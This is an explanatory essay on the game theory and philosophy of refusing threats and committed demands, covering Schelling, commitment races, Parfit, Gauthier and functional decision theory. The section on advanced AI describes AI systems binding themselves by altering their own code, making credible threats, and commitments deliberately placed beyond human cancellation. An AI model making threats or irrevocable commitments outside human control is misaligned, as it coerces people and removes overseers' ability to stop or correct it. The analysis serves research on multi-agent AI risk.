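# Refusing to yield to threats and committed demands

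## How committing first can pay

A refusal policy is a rule of not giving in to threats or take-it-or-leave-it demands, even when giving in would be better in the case at hand. Governments announce such rules for dealing with hostage-takers, and people who turn down insultingly small offers act as though they had one. In game theory and decision theory, refusal is a proposed remedy for a weakness of agents that always choose the best option in the situation they face. Anyone who can shape that situation beforehand can make giving in the agent's best option.

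A commitment is a step that fixes in advance what an agent will do, even if doing it later goes against the agent's interest. A commitment can back a threat, which is a declared intention to do something that would harm both the target and the threatener, and whose only purpose is to change what the target does. It can also back a committed demand, in which an agent asks for a certain share and has bound itself to let the deal fail if it gets less.

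### Chicken and the ultimatum game

In Chicken, two drivers, A and B, head straight at each other, and each wants the other to give way. The philosopher Bertrand Russell used the game to illustrate nuclear brinkmanship in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*. The numbers below are arbitrary, and mainly their order matters. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B swerves | B drives straight |
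|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A drives straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A player's best response is the option that gives them the most, given what the other player does. If B drives straight, A's best response is to swerve, since −1 beats −10. If B swerves, it is to drive straight. A's choice therefore depends on how likely A thinks B is to drive straight. If that probability is p, swerving gives A −p on average, while driving straight gives (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. Swerving is better whenever p is above one in ten.

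B wants to push A's estimate over that line, but talk alone may not do it, because A knows that B would also rather swerve than crash. If B pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in plain view, p becomes 1. A best-responder, meaning an agent that takes the other side's commitments as given and picks whatever is then best for itself, now swerves, so B gains by giving up an option. This works only if A is a best-responder, sees the wheel go, and has not already thrown out their own.

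In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of a sum and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection leaves both with nothing. With $10 to divide and three possible offers, the payoffs (proposer's first) are these:

| Offer to the responder | Responder accepts | Responder rejects |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |
| $5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| $9 | 1, 9 | 0, 0 |

A best-responder who cares only about the money accepts in every row, because even a dollar is more than nothing. A proposer who knows this offers $1. The rules make the offer final, so the proposer is committed without having to do anything else.

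Now suppose that, before any offer arrives, the responder visibly binds herself to reject everything below $9. The proposer can then get one dollar or nothing, so a best-responding proposer offers $9. The advantage comes from committing first, not from being the proposer. If the responder only announces the rule without binding herself, the announcement carries no weight in the standard analysis, because once a $1 offer is on the table, rejecting it costs her a dollar and gains her nothing.

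### Schelling on binding oneself

The classic statement of the general idea is in *The Strategy of Conflict* by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980, first published in 1960). Its chapter on bargaining first appeared as an article, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Schelling summarized the idea as "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In a later reminiscence, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled hitting on it in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, rather than the book itself.

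He started from a puzzle about haggling. Any price between the least a seller would take and the most a buyer would pay is better for both than no sale. But if both know these limits, then whatever price they settle on, at least one of them would have accepted a worse one, and the other knows it. They therefore can't settle on a price by reasoning about the prices alone.

A commitment can make a refusal credible. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants it for $16,000. Saying "I won't pay more" doesn't help if the seller knows that he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. He would therefore refuse it, which leaves the seller to accept $16,000 or keep the house.

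Schelling recognized two ways this could fail. The seller might offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, which would only move the haggling elsewhere. Or the seller might be so angry that he withholds the house out of spite. Schelling mentions spite only briefly, but the bet would not help the buyer against a seller who reliably reacted that way.

Real commitments tend to be less clear-cut. A union that wants a wage of $2, and expects management to counter with $1.60, may persuade its members that anything much below $2 would prove its negotiators incompetent. The negotiators then cannot settle for less even if they want to. Neither side can be quite sure how strong such a commitment is, and Schelling warned that one side may commit itself to more than the other can concede, causing talks to break down.

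To isolate the logic of commitment, Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. If each side knows the other's limit, the first to make a firm offer wins. He then supposed that the parties bargain by letter. A letter binds its writer on signing, but the other party learns of it only when it arrives, so both may sign before either letter is delivered. They are then bound to incompatible positions and no sale takes place, even though a price that suited both was available. Schelling also noted that slow mail benefits a party known to be out of reach, because no message can arrive in time to deter that party from committing.

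### Commitment races

A commitment race is a situation in which each agent gains by committing before the others, and so commits too early and with too little thought. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a post on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) described such races as a general hazard for agents he calls "consequentialists". He uses the word more narrowly than moral philosophers do, to mean agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how their present options came about. If someone's past malice has left such an agent with two bad options, it simply takes the less bad one.

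Kokotajlo argues that agents like this are both bullies and cowards. They are bullies because they will threaten anyone they think might give in and won't retaliate. They are cowards because they best-respond, adapting to whatever incentives others have set up. In a world of such agents, the one that commits first gains a large advantage.

Concern for reputation usually discourages agents from yielding. Kokotajlo grants that even an agent of this kind won't hand its lunch money to a school bully if it expects more bullying to follow. His claim concerns cases where the stakes are high enough, or the reputational effects weak enough, that the agent yields anyway. He also doesn't think repeated dealings always help. He points to the folk theorem, a result in game theory that players who meet repeatedly can settle into a very wide range of stable outcomes, including lopsided ones.

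In this argument, "first" refers to the order in which agents learn of each other's commitments, and clock time is only a metaphor for that order. Each agent learns about the others and makes choices on its own timeline, and at any point it submits to the commitments it has learned about so far. In Schelling's letters example, if one agent signs on Monday and its counterpart signs on Tuesday without having heard of the first letter, the counterpart cannot yield to it, so signing earlier gains the first agent nothing. Conversely, an agent that works out on Monday that its counterpart will commit on Tuesday, and adjusts to that, has moved second in this sense, even though it acted first.

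The less an agent knows about the others when it commits, the fewer commitments it has to yield to, though its own commitment will be less informed. Kokotajlo uses this to answer the objection that clever agents would foresee disaster and choose better commitments. He grants that they have a motive to think longer, but says the competing motive to commit early may lead them to commit before they are clever in the relevant ways. The agents would do better as a group if they learned more before anyone committed, but each gains by committing sooner.

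In the disaster he has in mind, two parties make incompatible commitments without knowing about each other's, like drivers in a game of chicken who both throw their steering wheels out the window. This can happen without malice. In his example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying but have slightly different ideas of what bullying is.

The post contains no proofs or measurements. Kokotajlo labelled its claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", and although he later added that they had stood the test of time, he concluded that he was not certain the problem was a big one. How badly an agent would rush to commit depends on how it weighs learning against committing, and he offers no model of that. The basic structure seems solid, though. Schelling's example of crossed letters leads to the same disaster, and it requires only that a commitment can take effect before the other side hears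 of it.

### Why advanced AI makes the worry sharper

People are bad at binding themselves, which offers some protection. Kokotajlo says he once resolved to be "updateless" from then on, meaning he would follow the policy he would have chosen before learning certain facts, such as what others have committed to. He is now glad that he had no way to make the resolution binding, but a program might have one. His main answer to the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society is that an AI could commit itself to something devastating by altering its own code. He adds that such commitments would be easier to believe, that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people are, and that reputation may restrain them less. Brutal threats also still occur among humans, especially where there is no authority over them.

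For a commitment to work, the other side's belief in it matters as much as whether it is binding. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that software agents could in theory read one another's code or run it on test inputs. An agent that can be inspected this way has little room to bluff, but it can easily prove that it can no longer yield.

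Hammond and colleagues treat the power to commit as "dual-use". Two parties who would both gain from a deal often fail to make it because one cannot trust the other to perform, and a credible commitment removes that obstacle. An AI system, for example, could bind itself to erase private information after using it, which no human negotiator can reliably do. But the same power makes threats credible. Ransomware is more profitable if the attacker can commit to restoring the victim's files on payment. Some commitments are convincing only to the extent that no human can cancel them, which is a reason to hand them over to machines. Hammond and colleagues' case study is Perimeter, the Soviet system known as "Dead Hand", which was designed to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. It made the threat of retaliation believable but left little chance of stopping a launch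 triggered by mistake.

This is mostly about the future. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents with commitment powers were not yet widespread and that agents inspecting each other's code had no practical applications yet. They mention commitment races only in passing, citing Kokotajlo's post.

Most of the remedies they discuss act on the agent that makes the commitment. They include limiting what AI systems may bind themselves to, keeping people in the loop, and looking for commitments that the parties can fairly renegotiate. Another approach protects the target by making it hard or useless to comply. Schelling had already given examples. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. The secret ballot prevents a voter from proving how he voted, so an intimidator cannot tell whether he obeyed.

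The more ambitious proposal is to refuse threats without using a commitment device. An agent with a refusal policy is able to give in, and might be better off doing so in a single case, but still refuses. In the game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel wins only against a driver who will swerve on seeing it happen. If others can recognise that an agent won't yield, they gain nothing by committing first against it and so have no reason to do it.

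## Why a known refusal removes the reason to threaten

Before making a threat, the threatener estimates the probability q that the target will yield. If the target yields, the threatener gains G. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat and loses C. If no threat is made, neither side gains or loses anything.

On average, then, a threat brings the threatener qG − (1 − q)C. This is positive only if qG exceeds (1 − q)C, which rearranges to

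q > C/(G + C).

Below that threshold, a threatener loses on average, so one who cares about the result won't make the threat. If the target is certain to refuse, q is zero and the threatener can only expect to lose C.

The example uses the same numbers throughout. Yielding transfers 4 from the target to the threatener. If the threat is carried out, the threatener loses 2 and the target loses 10.

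| | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target yields | 4 | −4 |
| Threat, and the target refuses | −2 | −10 |

The threshold is 2/(4 + 2), so a threat is worth making only if the target yields more than one time in three. A best-responder always yields, because it would lose 4 by yielding and 10 by refusing, and this makes it a good target. A known refuser would also lose 10 if it were threatened, but it isn't threatened, so it loses nothing.

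The target's loss of 10 doesn't appear in the formula because the threshold depends only on what the threatener stands to gain or lose. Doubling the target's loss would give a best-responder more reason to yield, but it wouldn't make a threat more worthwhile against someone who refuses regardless. If the threatener lost 10 instead of 2 by carrying out the threat, the target would have to yield more than 71 percent of the time for the threat to be worthwhile. If the threatener lost only 0.5, about 11 percent would be enough.

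All this assumes the threatener always follows through. A threatener that backs down half the time loses only 1 on average when the target refuses, so its threshold falls to one in five. But its threats are also weaker, since the target loses 5 on average by refusing, only slightly more than by yielding.

A target with a refusal policy loses 10 instead of 4 each time someone threatens it anyway, so the policy benefits the target only if it prevents more than 60 percent of the threats the target would have received if it yielded. Whether it does depends on who else is around and what the threatener can see.

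### When only some targets refuse

Suppose a threatener faces a large population in which some targets always refuse and the rest always yield. If it can't tell them apart, q is the share that yields. The threatener gains on average from threatening a random target as long as fewer than two thirds are refusers.

When half of them refuse, each threat earns the threatener 1 on average, so it threatens everybody. The yielders lose 4 each and the refusers lose 10. Each extra refuser helps everyone by making threats slightly less profitable, but in a large population one more makes no noticeable difference, and that refuser loses 6 more than it would have by yielding. If more than two thirds refuse, the threats stop for everyone, including the yielders, who did nothing to deter them.

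If the threatener can recognise refusers, it threatens only those who yield. A lone refuser is then safe even if everyone else gives in, and doesn't have to wait for others to refuse too.

This works even if the threatener sometimes misjudges its targets. Suppose again that half the population refuses, and that the threatener judges each target's type correctly four times in five. Only one in five of the targets that look like refusers would yield, which is below the threshold, so the threatener leaves them alone. It threatens those that look like yielders, because four in five of them would yield. A refuser is therefore threatened by mistake one time in five and loses 2 on average, while a yielder is threatened four times in five and loses 3.2. With these numbers, refusing is the better policy whenever the threatener judges correctly more than about 71 percent of the time.

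### Parfit's threat-ignorers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit worked through a version of this argument with imaginary people who are both "transparent" and "never self-denying". Transparent people can't lie convincingly. People who are never self-denying never do what they believe will be worse for themselves, so they give in to any threat they believe.

Now one of them becomes what Parfit calls a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out their threats, even when doing so harms them. Everyone can see this, so everyone believes the threats. The threat-fulfiller might make threats only in self-defence, but they could also refuse to take part in a joint project unless they get the largest share of the benefits. The others would agree, because a small share is better than none. The threat-fulfiller's terms are a committed demand, like the low offer in the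 ultimatum game. A worse threat-fulfiller could threaten to destroy everyone, themselves included, and so enslave the others.

According to Parfit, the best response to a threat-fulfiller is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats, even when they know that doing so will be worse for them. A threat-fulfiller has to carry out any threat they make, but they can choose not to make it. They otherwise avoid whatever would be worse for them, and threatening someone they know to be a threat-ignorer would clearly be worse for them.

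In an appendix, Parfit finds that the value of each disposition depends on what other people are like. Ignoring threats gains you nothing if nobody else is a threat-fulfiller, and gains you most if everybody else is. Even then, it can only keep you from becoming worse off than you were before anyone started threatening. The same is true in the numerical example, where the best a refuser can do is 0.

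To make actual gains, a person also needs to be trustworthy, meaning reliably disposed to keep promises even when keeping them brings a loss. Others will let a trustworthy person into agreements that benefit everyone as long as everyone keeps them, and will exclude someone who would break an agreement as soon as doing so was to their advantage. Unlike the profits of threatening, these gains don't require anyone else to lose.

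Parfit thinks a person would benefit at first from ignoring other people's threats while making some of their own. While everyone else still yields, the power to make credible threats is the most valuable disposition to have. It becomes less valuable as more people learn to ignore threats. Once everybody ignores them, it is useless and slightly dangerous, because its owner might foolishly make a threat and then have to carry it out. Parfit thinks that if everyone learned both to ignore threats and to make credible ones, the added risk might leave all of them worse off than if nobody had changed, even though each person does better by changing, whatever the others do.

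Parfit concludes that, in a world without deception, it would very probably be better for each person to become a trustworthy threat-ignorer. He denies that the benefit of having this disposition makes each act of ignoring a threat rational, and imagines an islander who is killed for refusing to hand over a coconut.

### Doing at least as well as a rock

In a reply to Kokotajlo's post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that commitment races occur only among agents that behave foolishly when someone shows them a commitment. He doubted that two highly intelligent agents would find no better way to divide $10 than to let whoever moved first take $9. His own agent would accept an excessive demand only some of the time, with the odds set so that the other side never gains by asking for too much, however early it committed.

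Kokotajlo mostly agreed. He had limited his claim to "consequentialists" in a narrow sense that excludes agents who reason as Yudkowsky recommends. But he worried about which agents people will actually build. On standard accounts of rationality, an agent should best-respond, and that works well in many settings, so an AI system might do it by design or pick up the habit early on. Yudkowsky conceded that he had described some properties a solution should have but couldn't derive the solution itself from first principles. His claim is therefore better read as a requirement on any sensible theory of bargaining than as a proven result.

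According to the LessWrong post *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), Yudkowsky argued that a rational agent should always do at least as well as a rock. Behaving like a rock is simple and takes little effort, so an agent that is doing worse than one should copy it. Nobody gains by threatening a rock, because it won't respond.

His example adds an option to the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version, two players each choose between Cooperate and Defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, either player can also press Nuke, which makes both lose 100. The players are programs that can read each other's code, or politicians with a record of doing what they say.

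Against a naive opponent, a player can adopt the strategy of pressing Nuke if the opponent doesn't cooperate and defecting if it does. The opponent cooperates because being cheated is better than losing 100. The strategy achieves nothing against a rock that always defects, so a player has no reason to adopt it. On this view, being able to respond to nuclear threats makes an agent worse off.

Two rocks, however, are stuck with mutual defection. Yudkowsky therefore wants an agent that can respond to offers that benefit both sides but cannot respond to threats. This is very close to Parfit's trustworthy threat-ignorer. The agent must be able to tell a threat from an offer, which can be hard in practice.

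Yudkowsky also allowed an exception. A rational agent may do worse than a rock if it meets someone who wants to punish a particular way of making decisions, even at a loss to themselves.

### What the argument takes for granted

Refusal deters a threat only under four conditions, any of which can fail: the threatener must know about the refusal, respond to incentives, lose something by carrying out the threat, and get no other benefit from doing so.

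In Parfit's example everyone is transparent, so others can tell who would ignore a threat. Real people are partly opaque, and he thought they would find it hard to convince others that they really are threat-ignorers. Observers give little weight to someone standing up to a small threat, because they know that even a person who would yield to a serious one has a reason to accept a small loss to look like a threat-ignorer. Refusals that risk serious harm would be convincing, but the policy was meant to make those unnecessary.

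A threatener might also prefer not to find out who refuses. If it threatens everyone without checking, it loses 2 on every refuser, but it also removes each individual's reason to become one, because refusing no longer keeps that individual from being threatened.

Some threateners don't respond to incentives because they are enraged or confused, or have forgotten whom they are dealing with. Others do respond to incentives, but may commit themselves before they know anything about the particular target, reasonably guessing that most targets will yield. Both kinds make their threats whatever the target's policy is. If such threats make up more than 40 percent of those a yielder would face, the target in the example does better by yielding, because refusing then prevents less than the 60 percent needed to justify it.

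The less a threatener would lose by carrying out a threat, the smaller the chance of yielding that makes the threat worthwhile. If it would lose nothing, the threat is worth making against anyone who has the slightest chance of yielding. If it would benefit from doing the harmful thing, it has no reason to hold back when the target refuses. Parfit calls such a declaration a warning, and observes that the strong can exploit the weak with warnings alone. Weapons that could destroy both sides might then help the weak, who could use them to make defensive threats. He thinks this may be part of why the French general Pierre Gallois welcomed nuclear proliferation. But Parfit considers the protection insecure, because the strong could become threat-ignorers too.

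Outsiders can also deter threats by punishing them, so targets don't need to refuse as often. Kokotajlo pointed out that most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, but kidnapping isn't a major problem in most places because governments suppress it. Suppose the police impose an average penalty of k on anyone who makes a threat, whether or not the target yields. The threshold then rises to (C + k)/(G + C). In the running example, a penalty of 4 makes the threat pointless even against a target that always gives in.

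Other payoffs can make threats more worthwhile. A hostage-taker who wants publicity may get it by carrying out the threat, even if nobody pays. If the publicity is worth 1, it halves the loss from following through, and the chance of payment needed to justify the threat falls from one in three to one in five. If it is worth 3, the hostage-taker comes out ahead even against someone certain to refuse, so refusal withholds the ransom but no longer removes the reason to threaten.

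*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* describes a harder hypothetical case, in which the other payoff comes from frightening bystanders. A threatener nukes the occasional rock on purpose, because if rocks went unharmed, its other victims would see that they'd be better off as rocks. Punishing one now and then keeps them convinced that surrender is their best option, which the threatener considers worth the damage to itself.

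The post gives no numbers, so the figures here come from the running example. Suppose the threatener can recognise every refuser, but its yielding victims would all start refusing if they saw refusers go unpunished. It therefore threatens everyone. It gains 4 from each target who yields and loses 2 on each who refuses, so it comes out ahead as long as fewer than two thirds of targets refuse. This is the same threshold as when it couldn't tell refusers from yielders. Being recognisable no longer protects an individual refuser, and deterring the threats again requires a large majority of targets to refuse.

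This requires a rather special situation, in which the threatener has many future victims who will hear about the punishment and conclude that they should give in. If enough of them conclude instead that they should all refuse, the threatener has taken a loss for nothing. Still, extortionists who depend on their reputation, such as protection rackets, seem to be in roughly this position. Yudkowsky's exception does cover a threatener who takes a loss to punish refusers, so the post doesn't refute his remark about rocks. It gives a self-interested reason why such threateners might exist, and if they are common, the exception covers many of the cases the rule was meant for.

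### Being exploited and being harmed

Kokotajlo and Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who works on conflict between AI systems, argued over how much a refusal policy protects against threateners like these. Kokotajlo had suggested an agent that maximises expected value as usual but has a nearly absolute rule against being exploited. The agent would check whether each action it considered amounted to giving in to exploitation, and if so, it would almost always choose something else.

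DiGiovanni doubted that this would work reliably. The rule protects the agent if potential exploiters choose their best response to it, but they may not. An exploiter can reason that compromising with others' demands would lose it bargaining power, and so adopt an equally rigid rule against settling for a fair share. He also suspected that some exploiters would decline to update on evidence about their opponents for the same reason. An agent that counts on such exploiters to adapt is then making much the same mistake as a bully that counts on its victims to yield.

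In reply, Kokotajlo said that protection against exploitation is different from protection against harm. Exploitation requires that the exploiter benefit. Nobody can exploit a rock, and nobody can use threats to exploit an agent that never gives in to them, whatever the threatener is like. But someone might still harm that agent without benefiting, which would leave it very unhappy though not exploited. In the running example, a yielder is exploited because it hands over 4 and the threatener gains 4. A refuser that meets an undeterred threatener is harmed but not exploited. It loses 10, more than the yielder does, and the threatener loses 2.

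DiGiovanni accepted the distinction but said it made the guarantee close to trivial, since an agent that never concedes to bullies obviously never loses anything by conceding. He wanted a policy that reliably leads to good outcomes, including against threateners who follow through even when doing so hurts them. He also objected to calling such threateners stupid, as Yudkowsky's claim seems to. They gain nothing by carrying out the threat once the target has refused, but they may have had good reasons to expect a gain when they committed to it.

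By the end, their views were close. Kokotajlo granted that an agent that judges policies by their consequences should adopt refusal only if it expects to meet few enough threateners of this kind, and that the logic of commitment races does not guarantee that there will be few. If there are many, most ways of resisting exploitation might not be worthwhile. An agent that cares about justice for its own sake could have further reasons to refuse.

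DiGiovanni and Kokotajlo both expected such threateners to be uncommon. DiGiovanni thought an agent would need fairly extreme values and little to lose before it would want to make such commitments, though he was unsure what AI systems with the wrong goals might want. Kokotajlo thought several factors probably favour fair and cooperative agents, but he wasn't confident they were strong enough to eliminate the problem. Neither estimated how many undeterred threateners there would be, and the case for refusing depends heavily on that number.

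## Whether it is rational to carry out a costly refusal

A policy of refusing threats can be worth adopting even if it doesn't stop all of them. In the running example, a refuser who is threatened anyway must either hand over 4 or refuse and lose 10. She adopted the policy to prevent other threats, and she keeps that benefit whatever she does now, so it isn't obvious why she should refuse and lose an extra 6.

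If other threateners are watching, she has an ordinary reason to refuse, since refusing protects her reputation, which may be worth more than 6 to her. Philosophers disagree about cases where refusing brings no further benefit, because nobody else will find out and she will never face another threat.

### Parfit's island

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit returns to the case of two transparent people who live on a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, aiming to make the other his slave by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. She can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer, and she does. She can reasonably expect this to be best for her, since he can see that threats no longer work on her. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. She ignores the threat, and he carries it out, killing them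 both.

Parfit concludes that she was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to keep the coconut. He therefore rejects the principle that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. The philosopher David Gauthier had defended a version of that principle. He held that people should aim to benefit themselves through their dispositions rather than through each separate act, and that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is in the agent's interests. Gauthier at first accepted the implication that keeping the coconut was rational.

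Gauthier later added the condition that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made her life go better. The islander loses that reason when she hears the threat, so she may hand over the coconut. Parfit responded by changing the story so that, without her disposition, she would have died some time ago. The disposition has then made her life go better overall, even though it is about to kill her, so under Gauthier's revised principle, she should keep the coconut. Parfit also supposes that a rescue party has just landed, so that by giving in she would lose a coconut but not her freedom. He sees no reason for her to die merely because the disposition once saved her life.

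Gauthier could say instead that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it still benefits the agent. That gives a sensible answer on the island, but Parfit points out that it undermines Gauthier's case for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they are negotiating an agreement, but it may not help them later, when they could secretly break it. Likewise, being a refuser is useful while someone is deciding whether to threaten you. If the threat comes anyway, and no others will follow, the disposition is no longer useful, so this version of the principle no longer supports acting on it.

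### The robber and the drug

In another of Parfit's examples, a robber says he will start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Ignoring the threat would be irrational. But giving in is dangerous too, because the robber may kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught. So the man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. Threats now have no effect on what he does, and he can't call the police, so the robber has less reason to kill anyone.

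Parfit thinks the man was rational to take the drug that made him temporarily irrational. But while the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that these acts do the man good, since they persuade the robber that threats are useless. Parfit then stipulates that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the crazy acts achieve nothing. On Gauthier's view, they are still rational because they come from an advantageous disposition, but Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

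This is a strong objection to the general principle, but refusing a threat isn't much like burning manuscripts, and any defence of costly refusal has to rest on the difference. The drugged man can't sensibly explain what he is doing, whereas a refuser may have thought her policy through, including the chance that someone would threaten her anyway, and can still explain it while she refuses.

### Gauthier's case for following through

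Gauthier's argument concerns situations in which an agent does best by intending to do something but not by doing it. As MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized*, Gauthier thinks that forming the intention is rational in such cases, and that acting on it is therefore rational too. He applied the idea to nuclear deterrence and to cooperation. He called the cooperative disposition "constrained maximization", which means pursuing your own interests while keeping agreements with people who will keep theirs, even when you could gain by cheating.

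In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier illustrates this with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would do better by harvesting together than alone. But the farmer with the earlier crop is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his own harvest is in, helping his neighbour would mean extra work for nothing in return. If he makes every decision by its future consequences, he won't return the help. His neighbour can see this, so they harvest alone. A farmer who can sincerely assure his neighbour that he will return the help does better, even after doing the extra work.

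Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the opportunities it creates. He sees no reason to call a way of deliberating rational if it makes your life go worse than another would.

He applies this to the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A wealthy donor will give you $1 million at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The donor is very good at reading intentions, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. Kavka thought it couldn't be rational to drink the toxin in the morning, because by then you have nothing left to gain from it. That makes it hard to form the intention the night before.

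Gauthier thinks you should drink the toxin. He points out that it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to release the toxin into your mouth at eight, if that would convince the donor. Deciding to drink would get you the same money without the unpleasant night. This is a good argument for being able to make such a decision, but Kavka could accept it and still say that, in the morning, drinking only makes you ill.

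### Deterrent intentions

Nuclear deterrence has the same structure with much higher stakes. A country may prevent an attack by intending to retaliate, although retaliating after an attack would only cause more harm. Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, considers a defender who knows that retaliating would be wrong. Intending to retaliate then seems evil, yet it may prevent serious offences without harming anyone. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, contrasts two positions. Kavka and the philosopher David Lewis treat whether to make the threat and whether to carry it out as logically independent questions. Dworkin and Gauthier hold that if the threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification.

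Lewis (1984) argues in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil. Gauthier called this inconsistent, arguing that anyone who accepts a policy must accept the actions it requires. Lewis replied that he was judging two different acts, forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow. Parfit adds that the policy doesn't strictly require retaliation, because its success depends on the intention and the act is an unwelcome side effect.

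The same seems true of refusal, because once someone has threatened a refuser anyway, refusing can't add to the protection she has already had. Kavka's moral worry applies less directly to refusal, because retaliation kills people who had no part in the attack, while a refuser may suffer most of the harm herself. It does apply when refusing puts someone else's life at risk.

Gauthier also argues that you can't sincerely intend to retaliate if you know you will have good reason not to and you expect to act rationally. Parfit doubts that this is always so, since the man in the robbery case makes himself act irrationally. He grants that it may be easier to acquire a useful disposition if you believe that acting on it is rational, but a belief can be useful and false. He imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless they are called Bertie and wearing a pink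 bow tie.

### Gauthier's partial retreat

By 1994 Gauthier had given up part of his own defence of deterrence. A farmer who returns his neighbour's help as promised is still better off than if he had never made the promise, but someone who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if they had never made it. The failure also shows them that making the threat was a mistake. A refusal policy, like deterrence, works best when the refuser never has to act on it, so it faces the same difficulty when it fails.

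Gauthier argued that carrying out a failed threat can be rational when the threat is part of a general policy. The agent should carry it out only if doing so would still leave her better off than if she had never adopted the policy. In the running example, an agent who yields to three threats loses 12. A refuser who deters two of the three and refuses the last loses 10, so Gauthier's test permits the refusal. If she deters only one threat and refuses another, she loses 10, while yielding to both would have lost her 8, so under the test she should give in.

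This test rules out what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, where carrying out a failed threat would lose more than the whole policy could gain. It also seems to rule out dying for a coconut. But in Parfit's revised island case, the islander would already be dead without her disposition. She is better off for having had it, even if she now dies, so the test still allows her to refuse when her rescuers are on the beach.

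Gauthier says little about refusal itself. He suggests that the rational response to a would-be threatener may be "a policy of threat resistance", and that threats might never be rational among fully rational people, but he develops neither idea.

### Functional decision theory on blackmail

Yudkowsky and another AI researcher, Nate Soares, defend costly refusal more radically, with a theory they call functional decision theory (FDT). The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had reviewed their paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, explains the theory and why he rejects it in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

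He compares FDT with causal decision theory (CDT). An agent who follows CDT evaluates each option by what would happen if she chose it, while an agent who follows FDT considers what would happen if FDT recommended that option to anyone in her situation. The difference matters when other people can predict what the agent will do.

Suppose a blackmailer has discovered someone's indiscretion. If the target refuses to pay and exposes the blackmail, both suffer, and the target loses more than by paying. A CDT agent therefore pays, which makes it worth blackmailing. An FDT agent reasons that blackmailers would have a reason to blackmail agents like it if FDT recommended paying, but would mostly leave them alone if FDT recommended refusing. So it refuses, even after the demand has arrived. It chooses as though it were settling the policy now, so it doesn't need to have adopted one beforehand.

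Schwarz objects to refusing with a case in which a blackmailer will reveal something that would ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting how people will react, though not infallible. You are certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone else. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you should still refuse, because someone who refuses probably wouldn't have faced the demand. Schwarz calls this insane, because you already face the demand and nothing you choose now can change that.

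FDT recommends refusing here only if the blackmailer is extremely reliable. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, and the blackmailer always targets people who would pay, each of whom loses $1. Refusing then does better on average only if the blackmailer mistakenly targets fewer than one refuser in 100,000. With a less accurate blackmailer, FDT should recommend paying too. The example still shows what FDT implies, but few real blackmailers could meet its conditions.

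Schwarz admits that his reaction to the case isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He gives more weight to whether FDT agents do better. Once the demand has arrived, the CDT agent does far better because it loses only $1. FDT agents may do better over a lifetime if others know how they decide and leave them alone. But that depends on the environment, and an engineer wouldn't want to build an FDT agent for a world where someone punishes agents for using FDT.

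He also objects to how FDT evaluates options. It requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out what would follow. In the blackmail case, the agent oddly judges refusal mainly by imagining situations with nothing to refuse, because the blackmailer probably wouldn't make a demand if FDT recommended refusing.

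Schwarz would get the benefits of refusal by changing what the agent wants. If a CDT agent is proud enough to prefer ruin for both itself and the blackmailer to giving in, refusing is its best option, and a blackmailer who knows this won't threaten it. This avoids the theoretical difficulties of FDT, but it doesn't quite remove the original puzzle. Lewis considered a similar move for deterrence, in which a person forms an intention by giving themselves a desire to carry it out. If the new desire doesn't fit with the rest of what they want, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense, though this problem doesn't arise for someone who was proud all along.

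### Acts and commitments

Much of this disagreement might come from the two sides answering different questions. One side asks which act is best for someone in this situation, and the other asks which commitment would have been best. In Schwarz's case, the best act is to pay the $1 and the best commitment is not to pay, and both answers can be correct. FDT would then be a theory of what to commit to, not a rival to CDT.

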